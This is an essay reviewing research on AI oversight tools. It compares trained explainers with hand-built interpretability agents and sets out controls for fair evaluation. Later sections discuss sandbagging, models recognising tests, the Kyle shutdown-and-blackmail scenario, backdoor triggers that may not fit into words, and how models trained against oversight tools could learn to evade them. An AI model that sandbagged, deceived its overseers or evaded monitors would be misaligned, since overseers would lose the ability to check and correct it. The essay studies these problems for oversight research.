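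Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on such questions. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 questions based on Claude Opus investigations that cost about $26,000, so it may mainly have learned the stronger model's skill at choosing experiments. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B therefore investigated itself and learned from about 40,000 questions.

Both models improved on new CHIVE questions, including some based on conversations from a different source. Their AUC came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, which read the same transcripts without special training. This gives some support to Steinhardt's claim that training can make a small model as good at oversight as a much larger general one, at least for this narrow task. But neither model clearly beat Opus on the main test, and a hand-built agent that can run the edit doesn't need a prediction.

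A harder test used hints, which neither model had seen in this training. Some questions asked whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong, after the user had given an opinion. Others were multiple-choice questions with cues such as a professor's supposed answer. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer. The table shows how often they said yes when the hint had affected their answer and when it hadn't.

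| Model making the prediction | User's opinion: hint mattered | User's opinion: hint didn't matter | Multiple choice: hint mattered | Multiple choice: hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
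| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no. Training made both much better at telling the cases apart, but the small model still gave many false positives on multiple-choice questions, and the large one missed most of the hints that had influenced it.

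Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behavior in their own words, using the agent's reports as examples. This would be more useful to an overseer, who may not know which edit to ask about, but it worked less well. In the hint test, the large model's accuracy at deciding whether to credit the hint rose from 59% to 68%, while the small model didn't improve. On new CHIVE cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific and confidently worded but often wrong.

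The models showed no sign of drawing on private knowledge of themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did. Li, Guo and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but only in the narrower hint setting. The difference remains unexplained. It may be that a model must first learn its own general patterns of behavior before any private knowledge can help, and that this takes more data when the questions are so varied.

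Earlier training on hints had carried over less well to other questions. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that reveals what influenced them, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts how the first would answer a changed version of the question, such as one without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to make the influence clear, then trains on the new version.

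The method worked very well for hints. On one set of logic problems, the share of influential hints that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across the experiments with hints, a score combining detections and false alarms rose by about 35 points. But when the changed question was a related one, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, the second model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Training on one kind of question didn't improve results on the other. The method also worked much better for hints that favored an answer than for hints that argued against one.

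CHIVE's training may have carried over to hints because its data is more varied. The comparison is loose, however, because Hase and Potts trained a model's reasoning, while Karvonen and colleagues got their clearest gains by training yes-or-no answers. Karvonen and colleagues also had mixed results when they trained full explanations, so predicting the effect of a given edit seems easier to teach than explaining a behavior from scratch. They also suggest training activation-reading tools on CHIVE's data, which would reward the tools for finding the causal links that their outputs now lack.

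## What would a fair comparison require?

No published study appears to have compared a trained explainer with a hand-built agent on the same questions, about the same model, at the same cost, though two come close. Karvonen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with models trained on CHIVE's experiments, but Opus could only read the transcript. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trains it to answer questions about the same model's behavior as an assistant. On five tests, such as detecting flattery or false claims to have run code, the observer's average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle. None of these systems could run experiments, so the study doesn't show how a hand-built agent would have done.

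### Separating training from access

A fair comparison would vary two things independently: whether the explainer was trained for the job, and what it can see.

| | Transcript only | Transcript and fresh samples | Transcript and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | A general model reads the conversation | A hand-built agent edits prompts and reruns the subject model | A hand-built agent uses tools that measure activations |
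| Trained | A model trained to predict the subject model from text | A model trained to choose experiments | An activation oracle, Predictive Concept Decoder or natural language autoencoder |

The difference between the rows shows what training adds, and the difference between the columns shows what access adds. If a study only compares an activation oracle with a general model reading the transcript, its results can't separate the effect of training from the effect of access.

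A fair comparison would test two versions of the off-the-shelf systems. One would run on the model the trained explainer started from, to isolate the effect of training. The other would run on the strongest general model available, because that is what an overseer would use. In the last column, the off-the-shelf agent would need something like labeled SAE features, since general models are poor at reading raw activations. SAEs also require training, so the compute for that should count toward the agent's budget.

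All the systems have to explain the same subject model, which is difficult when the explainer shares the subject's weights. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, training the observer also changed the assistant, and simply asking the changed assistant about its behavior gave an AUC of 0.892, up from 0.776. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models to make their behavior and their explanations agree. Training the model's behavior made it easier to predict even without the explanation, with accuracy rising from 73.0% to 78.5%. A before-and-after comparison could wrongly credit the explanations with that gain. The safest choice is to have every system explain the original model.

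Another problem is that an agent asked whether an edit would change the subject model's answer can simply try the edit, which is why Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow this. One solution is to reveal the questions only after each system has studied the case with whatever access it has, written an explanation, and lost access to the subject model. A reader would then use the explanation to predict the effects of edits the agent hadn't tried.

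Every system should also get the same number of attempts, and its score should be the average across them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, the one-shot system's groupings of attention heads in the Mary and John task scored −0.08 on average, but its best run scored 0.21, the same as the experts' grouping. Someone who saw only the best run would think the system had matched the experts.

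### What each control catches

The transcript-only column is the baseline. Without it, a tool can get credit for information that anyone could have read in the conversation. None of the activation tools beat this baseline on CHIVE's questions.

The choice of questions can also affect the ranking. Karvonen and colleagues removed between a third and two thirds of the questions because the cause of the behavior was too vague. On the questions that passed all their filters, the trained models and Opus were about equal. On the unfiltered set, the trained models were slightly ahead, by 0.015 and 0.033 in AUC, mostly because they did better on the vague cases. A fair comparison should report both results.

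The next control removes the activations, as Jakkli and colleagues did when they tested activation oracles on censored topics. If the explainer gives the same answer without them, the answer must have come from the question or the explainer's own knowledge. But an explainer may behave strangely when its usual input is missing. Swapping in activations from another case avoids this problem, and the answer should change to fit the new activations if the explainer is using them.

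*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a check of this kind on models with secret words. After extra training, an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B mentioned the right secret word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. In most cases, it mentioned a different model's secret word less than 2% of the time, which suggests that it hadn't simply learned to mention more concrete nouns.

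A subtler swap uses activations from the same model in a similar conversation. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) trained monitors to predict a model's behavior from activations that didn't come from the run in which the behavior occurred. These monitors recovered most of the performance of monitors that used the original activations. Much of the information a monitor uses may therefore be common to similar transcripts. The original activations gave a small but consistent advantage. It could be larger in cases where rephrasing the prompt changed the model's behavior, so the test should include many such cases.

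Explanations can be swapped too. Lek and colleagues gave a reader model either the right explanation or one written for a similar text with a different answer, then calculated

log [p(y | right explanation) / p(y | swapped explanation)]

where p(y) is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. A score of zero means that the right explanation helped no more than the swapped one. The average rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 to between 1.2 and 2.4 early in training. At 1.2, the right explanation typically makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely as the swapped one does. For an agent, the equivalent control is to shuffle its experimental results.

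Another control is to train a different model on the same data about the subject model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* does this with two larger models, which scored only 0.684 and 0.647, and takes their lower scores as evidence that sharing weights with the subject model helps. But an outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the two larger models may just have been poor monitors. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage from shared weights when they trained Qwen and Llama to predict each other.

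### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A good score should also depend on the subject model having learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), presented at ICLR in 2026. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama-3.1-70B then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which highlighted words activated each feature.

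The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest of these models and differed more in small ones such as Pythia-70M. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

The descriptions of the random networks may have been correct. A network with random weights still processes the same word consistently, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "river" and a language model can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas. The usual score doesn't take that difference into account.

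A fair comparison should run each system on both the subject model and a randomized copy of it, and count only how much better the system scores on the real model. This works best for feature labels and reconstruction scores. It is less useful for questions about behavior, because a random network outputs only gibberish.

### New questions about natural and implanted behavior

The questions should be newer than the training data of every model involved, including the agent's underlying model and any judge. Otherwise a system can answer from memory, as Claude Opus 4.1 could have done with the Mary and John circuit. When Karvonen and colleagues tested whether Claude could guess the causes that an autoencoder had uncovered, they used Opus 4.1 and 4.5 because both models' training data ended before the autoencoder paper came out. A trained explainer may also have seen the test questions in its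 own training set. Of the first 5,000 prompts set aside for CHIVE's tests, 286 had to be dropped because they also appeared in the training data.

The test needs both implanted and natural behaviors. Implanted behaviors have known causes, but they can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Natural behaviors are more realistic, and experiments can often reveal their causes. In one of CHIVE's cases, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning included the claim that the show "was a big hit". But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

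Karvonen and colleagues studied only behaviors that occurred in at least 30% of responses, because rarer ones are harder to measure. Rare behaviors may matter most for oversight, so the implanted set should include some. Results for natural and implanted behaviors should be reported separately, since a system good at finding implanted secrets could do poorly on everything else.

### Measuring overfitting

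The main measure of overfitting is the gap between a system's score on its own verifier and its score on one it has never met:

gap = score on own verifier − score on new verifier

Both scores have to use the same scale. Suppose each verifier is a language model that reads an explanation and answers questions about the subject model, and the score is the percentage it gets right. The trained explainer learns from the first verifier's scores, and the agent uses the same scores to revise its explanations. The second verifier comes from a different developer, and neither system sees its scores. The numbers below are invented.

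| System | Stage | Own verifier | New verifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | Before training | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Trained explainer | After training | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Hand-built agent | First draft | 70% | 69% | 1 point |
| Hand-built agent | After revision | 80% | 72% | 8 points |

The trained explainer improved by 25 points on its own verifier but only 7 on the new one, so 18 points of its gain didn't carry over. The agent improved by 10 and 3 points respectively, so 7 didn't carry over. The trained explainer overfitted more but also made more real progress. In both cases, a little under a third of the improvement was real. The agent still gives better explanations, scoring 72% on the new verifier compared with 65% for the trained explainer.

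The starting gap matters because the new verifier may simply be worse at using explanations. When Choi and colleagues replaced their simulator with an off-the-shelf one, their neuron explainer's average score fell by 0.23. The human expert's score fell by 0.21, even though the expert had made far fewer attempts per neuron, so most of the explainer's drop probably came from the change of simulator, not from overfitting.

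One new verifier may not be enough, since two language models can miss the same errors. Lek and colleagues used separate judges for usefulness, accuracy and writing. Usefulness improved during training while accuracy and writing got worse, which a single new verifier could have missed.

### Scoring predictions

When a system predicts behavior, it should give probabilities, which the Brier score can then grade. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened:

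Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is a predicted probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a system gives three edits a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of changing the subject model's answer, and only the first one does. Its score is

[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 ≈ 0.137

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Giving a 90% chance to something that doesn't happen adds 0.81 before averaging, so the score penalizes the confident false claims that trained explainers often make.

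The score also penalizes exaggerated confidence. If an edit has an 80% chance of mattering and a system predicts a probability of q, the system's expected score is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q². This is lowest, at 0.16, when q is 0.8. Claiming certainty (q = 1) would raise it to 0.20.

AUC is still useful, but it depends only on the order of the predictions. A system that gave 51% to every edit that mattered and 49% to every other edit would have a perfect AUC of 1, but its Brier score would be about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time.

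Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the outcome can also be a frequency. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trained its observer partly to predict how likely a behavior was after an edit, with a reward based on the Brier score against the rate measured from samples. If the behavior appeared in 24 of 30 samples, the target would be 0.8, and a prediction of 0.6 would have a squared error of 0.04.

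### Does a person learn anything?

Steinhardt proposes measuring whether people can answer new questions about the subject model after using the system. In a simple version, researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would study only the subject model's transcripts, the second would study them with the agent, and the third would study them with the trained explainer. Everyone would get the same amount of time, then answer new questions without help. A system's score would be its group's accuracy minus the accuracy of the transcript-only group.

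*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with this structure. In one example, a classifier reads a sentence about a person and decides whether the person is a nurse, a physician or a surgeon. The reader first learns about the task and the concepts that matter for each job, then sees some of the classifier's decisions with explanations, and finally predicts its decisions on new sentences. The last step includes no explanations, because an explanation that listed "surgery" as an important concept would give away the answer.

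Human studies are expensive, so Poché and colleagues used language models as readers. They ran 24,560 versions of the test with GPT-4o mini for about $7. Such a test is useful because standard measures can miss what helps readers. Singular value decomposition, one way of extracting concepts, did better than a rival method on several of those measures but gave readers less useful concepts.

Poché and colleagues cite evidence that simulated readers tend to agree with human ones, but don't consider simulated readers a replacement for human studies. The choice of reader can reverse a result. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the trained models' explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones. Simulated readers could therefore screen many versions of each system, and people could test the finalists. If people ranked the finalists differently than the simulated readers did, the simulated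 results would not be a good guide.

### When does training pay for itself?

A trained explainer costs a lot up front and little per explanation, while an agent's costs are mostly per explanation. Let F be the cost of training, a the agent's cost per explanation and t the trained explainer's. The two approaches cost the same when F + tN = aN, so training pays for itself after

N = F / (a − t)

explanations. If a is no greater than t, it never does.

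Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B in 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, which is 576 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the training cost F is $1,440. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. If each of the autoencoder's explanations costs $0.01, training would pay for itself after about 850 explanations (1,440 / 1.69) at the agent's higher price, or about 3,800 (1,440 / 0.38) at the lower one.

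Training cost varies greatly between methods. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 GPU-hours to train an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. The CHIVE data for training Qwen3-8B to predict its own behavior cost about $26,000 before any training began. The table uses the same hourly price and $0.01 per explanation throughout.

| What the up-front cost covers | F | Break-even if the agent costs $1.70 | Break-even if the agent costs $0.39 |
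|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle, Qwen3-8B | $25 | 15 | 66 |
| Activation oracle, Llama-3.3-70B | $225 | 130 | 590 |
| Autoencoder, Gemma-3-27B | $1,440 | 850 | 3,800 |
| CHIVE data, Qwen3-8B | $26,000 | 15,000 | 68,000 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the published costs come from different tasks. The agent's explanation describes a feature, and an overseer can reuse it whenever that feature is active. The autoencoder's explanation describes one activation at one token, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would cost $100 at the assumed price. The $1,440 leaves out the warm start and any failed runs, and none of the figures include researchers' time.

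F also recurs for each new subject model. However, a developer might not have to retrain the autoencoder after every update. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to work on closely related versions of the same model, although they didn't study this carefully. Agents may also become cheaper. Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B could run successful CHIVE investigations for less than a tenth of what Opus cost. An agent that cost $0.19 per explanation would raise the autoencoder's break-even point to 8,000 explanations.

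The number of explanations also determines what "the same total compute" means. For 1,000 explanations, the autoencoder would cost $1,440 + $10, so an agent with the same budget could spend $1.45 on each. For 10,000, the agent would have only about $0.15 for each, less than half the cost of Parkhamchuk and Payne's cheapest investigation. Researchers should test several numbers of explanations, since choosing only one could determine which method wins.

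### Which results would favor each approach?

The best result for training would be a trained explainer that beat both the off-the-shelf copy of its base model and the strongest general model, with the same access and at the same cost. It would also have to keep its lead on natural behaviors, with a new verifier and with human readers. If it beat only the untrained copy, training would have worked, but an overseer would still do better with the strongest general model.

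Hand-built agents would have the better case if their experiments led to predictions as accurate as the trained explainer's at the same cost, or if most of the explainer's advantage disappeared with a new verifier. The same would be true if switching the agent to a newer general model improved it more than training improved the explainer, since the switch requires no retraining.

Some results would favor neither approach as it stands. If a trained model that read only the transcript did as well as one that also read activations, training would be useful but access to the model's internals would not. That would help outside overseers, who often can't get the weights. If a general model reading the transcript matched everything else, neither experiments nor training would be worthwhile for those questions. If agents were more accurate but trained explainers were much cheaper at high volume,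 the choice would depend on how many explanations an overseer needs and how much harm a wrong one would do.

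## What if claims cannot be checked, or the overseen model adapts?

A fair comparison needs questions with known answers, but overseers often want to know things that nobody can look up, such as what a model believes or why it acted as it did. *Misalignment classifiers* describes two agents that fail a test for dangerous capabilities, one by mistake and the other on purpose (sandbagging). Their transcripts could be identical, so a training signal based only on those transcripts can't teach an explainer to tell the two apart. An approach that works only when behavior reveals the answer would fail on models capable enough to hide what they are doing, so it would not be scalable oversight.

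Rare misconduct is also hard to detect. If an agent runs a model 3,000 times and sees no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). More runs of the same test won't help if the model misbehaves only when it doesn't detect a test.

In the forum discussion of Steinhardt's proposal, a reader asked how developers could train an overseer for tasks that are hard to check, such as spotting cheating that fools expert programmers. The reader also asked whether oversight tools would keep working if developers trained models to satisfy them, and what would happen if the subject model tried to deceive its overseer.

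### Can hard questions be built from easy ones?

Steinhardt's argument starts from the premise that answers are easy to check. He replied that properties that are hard to check should reduce to simpler ones that are easy to check. An assistant that understood the simpler concepts and how they combine could explain reasoning that nobody can check directly. For example, a claim that a model sandbagged might reduce to three claims: the model knew the right answer, it recognized the test, and it answered wrongly because it recognized the test.

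The last of these claims is about a cause, and experiments can sometimes settle such claims. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". If that feature led to the answer, replacing it with one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers replaced it, and the answer changed as predicted. We can't derive such a precise prediction from the claim that the model was hiding its ability.

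Errors also accumulate when an explanation has several parts. If it depends on five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In Anthropic's autoencoder study, the text supported 64% of thematic claims. If each of the five claims had a 64% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be 11%.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested one such claim, that a hint had caused a model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. The hints included a professor's opinion and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. For every hint that changed an answer, a control prompt used the same kind of hint to point to the answer the model had already given without one. The transcripts looked alike, so only a run without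 the hint could show whether it had changed the answer.

A simple classifier trained on the activations separated them fairly well, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.87. But none of the 1,095 autoencoder explanations mentioned a hint. Giving monitors these explanations produced at most 8% of the possible improvement over giving them explanations from other cases. The study covered only one token per prompt, so the hint might have appeared in explanations of other tokens. An activation oracle did no better, but its only instruction was "Describe this text."

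This result shows that a fact can be present in the activations and easy to check by experiment, yet not reach the overseer. It doesn't refute Steinhardt's reply, because developers could train an explainer on exactly this kind of question. But the reply also requires an assistant to understand how concepts combine, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their autoencoders currently can't show how representations combine across layers. There is also no test for plans and intentions equivalent to rerunning the question without the hint.

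### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

The most thorough attempt to validate an explainer when the right answer is unknown concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But the autoencoder's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

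To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each. A grader read the autoencoder's explanation for each token and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any explanation referred to being in a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

They then made three comparisons in which the model's belief should be stronger on one side than on the other.

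| Comparison | Method | Measured awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and real use | 16 evaluations compared with real conversations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 4% on ordinary coding transcripts |
| Stronger and weaker internal signal | Steering toward or away from a direction taken from prompts about being tested | Moved as expected on all six evaluations |
| Original and more realistic prompts | Claude rewrote the users' messages | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise |

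On seven of the ten evaluations where measured awareness was above 5%, the model never mentioned being in a test. According to Anthropic, measured awareness was 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but below 1% on real conversations with Claude. The 4% figure comes from two of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 14%, so a result just above 5% means little.

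Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The reading also depends on their choice to sample 50 tokens. If the explanations were independent, a reading of 26% would require only about 0.6% of them to mention a test, and sampling 100 tokens would raise the reading to 45%.

In the blackmail test, measured awareness was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test. Part of the reason is that a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short passage in a response of several thousand. But the explanations for tokens right next to the open statements didn't express awareness either, so sampling isn't the only cause. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware.

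### What agreement in direction shows

These results are good evidence that something in Opus 4.6's activations differs between tests and real use, and that the autoencoder can detect it even when the model's output doesn't mention it. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the results don't show that the model holds a belief. A state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. One explanation counted as showing awareness described the text as "consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognize the format of a famous benchmark without concluding that anyone was testing its conduct.

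An overseer would not need to call the state a "belief" if an experiment showed that it changes what the model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic study, comes closer to showing this. It found internal representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, and removing them could cause bad behavior that the model had not otherwise shown. This links the model's recognition of a test to its behavior, although removing a representation can also have side effects.

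A simpler method is to ask the model afterward whether it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder because the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. They speculate that the autoencoder's descriptions are more likely to be honest, because training rewards it for describing the activation fully.

Even an honest explanation could be wrong. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and researchers then secretly swapped the pictures. Many people didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers knew these reasons were wrong because they had a record of the original choice, but overseers have no such record of a model's motives.

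Anthropic advises confirming explanations by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that this works best for ordinary behavior and worst for hidden goals, where there is no known answer to check against in a deployed model. They propose that an autoencoder report what identifies an activation separately from what the activation supposedly does, and mark the second as a hypothesis until an experiment supports it. One way to test a hypothesis is to edit it and steer the model, as in the rabbit and mouse experiment. The model's response provides some evidence if the edit changes the reconstructed activation, but if it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support.

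### Information that may not fit into words

A language model may be unable to express some of the information in a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. The model might be unable to say what the trigger is, even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found a similar gap in a more ordinary setting. Models computed signals that a simple classifier could use to predict when they would fail to name something. But when the models rated their own likelihood of success from 0 to 100, the ratings did no better than chance. A trained explainer might do better, since the study tested only what models say about themselves.

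The global workspace study looked for the representations that a model can put into words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an activation h affects the model's final-layer activations at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Researchers multiply an activation by J and convert the result into word scores, which gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Only a few of these representations are strongly active at once, and most of the model's processing happens outside them. Anthropic reports that when researchers suppressed these representations, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

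This is partly reassuring, because a plan to deceive an overseer probably takes several steps of reasoning, so at least some of it should pass through representations that words can describe. But a backdoor or a habit of flattering users might work automatically and never appear there. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### Overseeing a model that deceives

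Steinhardt hopes that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch a deceptive subject model. He argues that the overseer could be much smaller than a frontier model and so less likely to develop strange properties.

Most current explainers are full-size copies of their subject models. A copy could inherit any tendency to deceive, and training it to describe activations may not remove that tendency. A smaller explainer would avoid this problem, but a more capable model might fool it more easily. The reader similarly argued that an increasingly capable model could learn to deceive even an overseer that was superhuman at judging outputs.

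Developers can weaken any oversight tool by training models to satisfy it, because a model may learn to pass the check without improving at what the check was meant to measure. The reader suggested using the tools mainly to audit models, which would give the models less chance to learn to evade them, but worried that this restriction would make the tools much less useful. Steinhardt agreed with most of this and suggested studying how training data shapes behavior, which might lead to better training methods.

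*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the case for auditing with an example. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals. An alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tests only finished models and discards those that fail, the chance that a model that passes is aligned is

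(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer instead trains models to pass, and they can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, the chance stays at about 10%. Auditing is therefore more useful than the reader feared, but it is expensive. Only 18% of models would pass, so the developer would need five to six complete training runs on average to get one that passes.

The benefit also depends heavily on the quality of the test. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 2%. Agents with an autoencoder found the hidden motive in Anthropic's test at most 15% of the time. If an audit caught 15% of misaligned models and never accused an aligned one, a pass would raise the chance of alignment from 10% to less than 12%. Real audits might do better, since an auditor can notice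 that something is wrong without finding the motive.

A commenter added that training ideas may succeed or fail together, so if alignment is too hard for any of them to work, discarding models and trying again won't help. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects to sharply dividing training from auditing, because ordinary training objectives already include many things related to alignment. How well developers can still measure alignment depends on what they leave out of training, so if they use one explainer during training, they would need another check that was not used in training.

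### How the two approaches fail

Hand-built agents can run new experiments on unanticipated questions, but they can misread the results. Suppose an agent suppresses a model's internal signal that it is being tested, and the model's score on a dangerous task goes up. The model may have been sandbagging, or the change may have made it less cautious in general. The agent would need further experiments to find out, and it might stop too soon or favor the explanation it expected. A researcher could at least rerun the experiment and test the other explanation.

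Trained explainers can answer almost any question, including many that their training never covered, and an overseer can't tell from the answer how far the explainer is extrapolating. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of the activation oracles they had trained about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a reason about making a brand name memorable. Simple changes to the wording of questions also shifted the oracles' scores by as much as 10%. Autoencoders aren't influenced by a question, but an overseer can't direct them to the motive that matters.

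Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating an explainer's causal claims as only suggestive, but an agent could test them. Claims about motives are harder to test because several motives may predict the same result, as with Llama's refusals.

### Could a safety case rest on a concept bottleneck?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Another reader suggested to Steinhardt that safety cases could rest on concept bottlenecks, for much the same reasons they might rest on a model's chain of thought. If a model can't carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing down the steps, a monitor that reads those steps has a chance to catch it. The reader thought bottlenecks might scale better than chain of thought and stay more reliable when a model understands its situation. A model that knows someone is reading its chain of thought might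 leave things out, but it may have less control over the activations it needs for the task.

The comparison has a serious weakness. A model's later reasoning can depend on its chain of thought, so the text is part of the process it describes. The bottleneck in a Predictive Concept Decoder, however, lies outside the subject model, between the encoder and the decoder. It limits what the decoder can use, but not what the subject model can compute or do. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* similarly notes that an autoencoder's explanations come from a separate model after the fact and never influence the subject model.

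Llama could therefore plan something harmful without the plan showing up in any of its 16 listed concepts. Similarly, the jailbreak that split a harmful request into separate words often didn't show up in the list. To rely on the list, developers would have to show that the encoder rarely misses dangerous concepts and that people can recognize those concepts from the labels. The published tests so far don't show either.

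The argument would be stronger if the subject model itself had a bottleneck that forced it to reason through readable concepts. Developers could build models this way, though the models might be less capable. The representations that the Jacobian lens detects might already be a partial bottleneck, since Claude did much worse at complex reasoning without them. A safety case built on them would still have to address harmful behavior that requires no deliberate reasoning. Steinhardt welcomed the suggestion and asked which tasks such a case should include, because Transluce was assembling a set of tasks for testing interpretability assistants.
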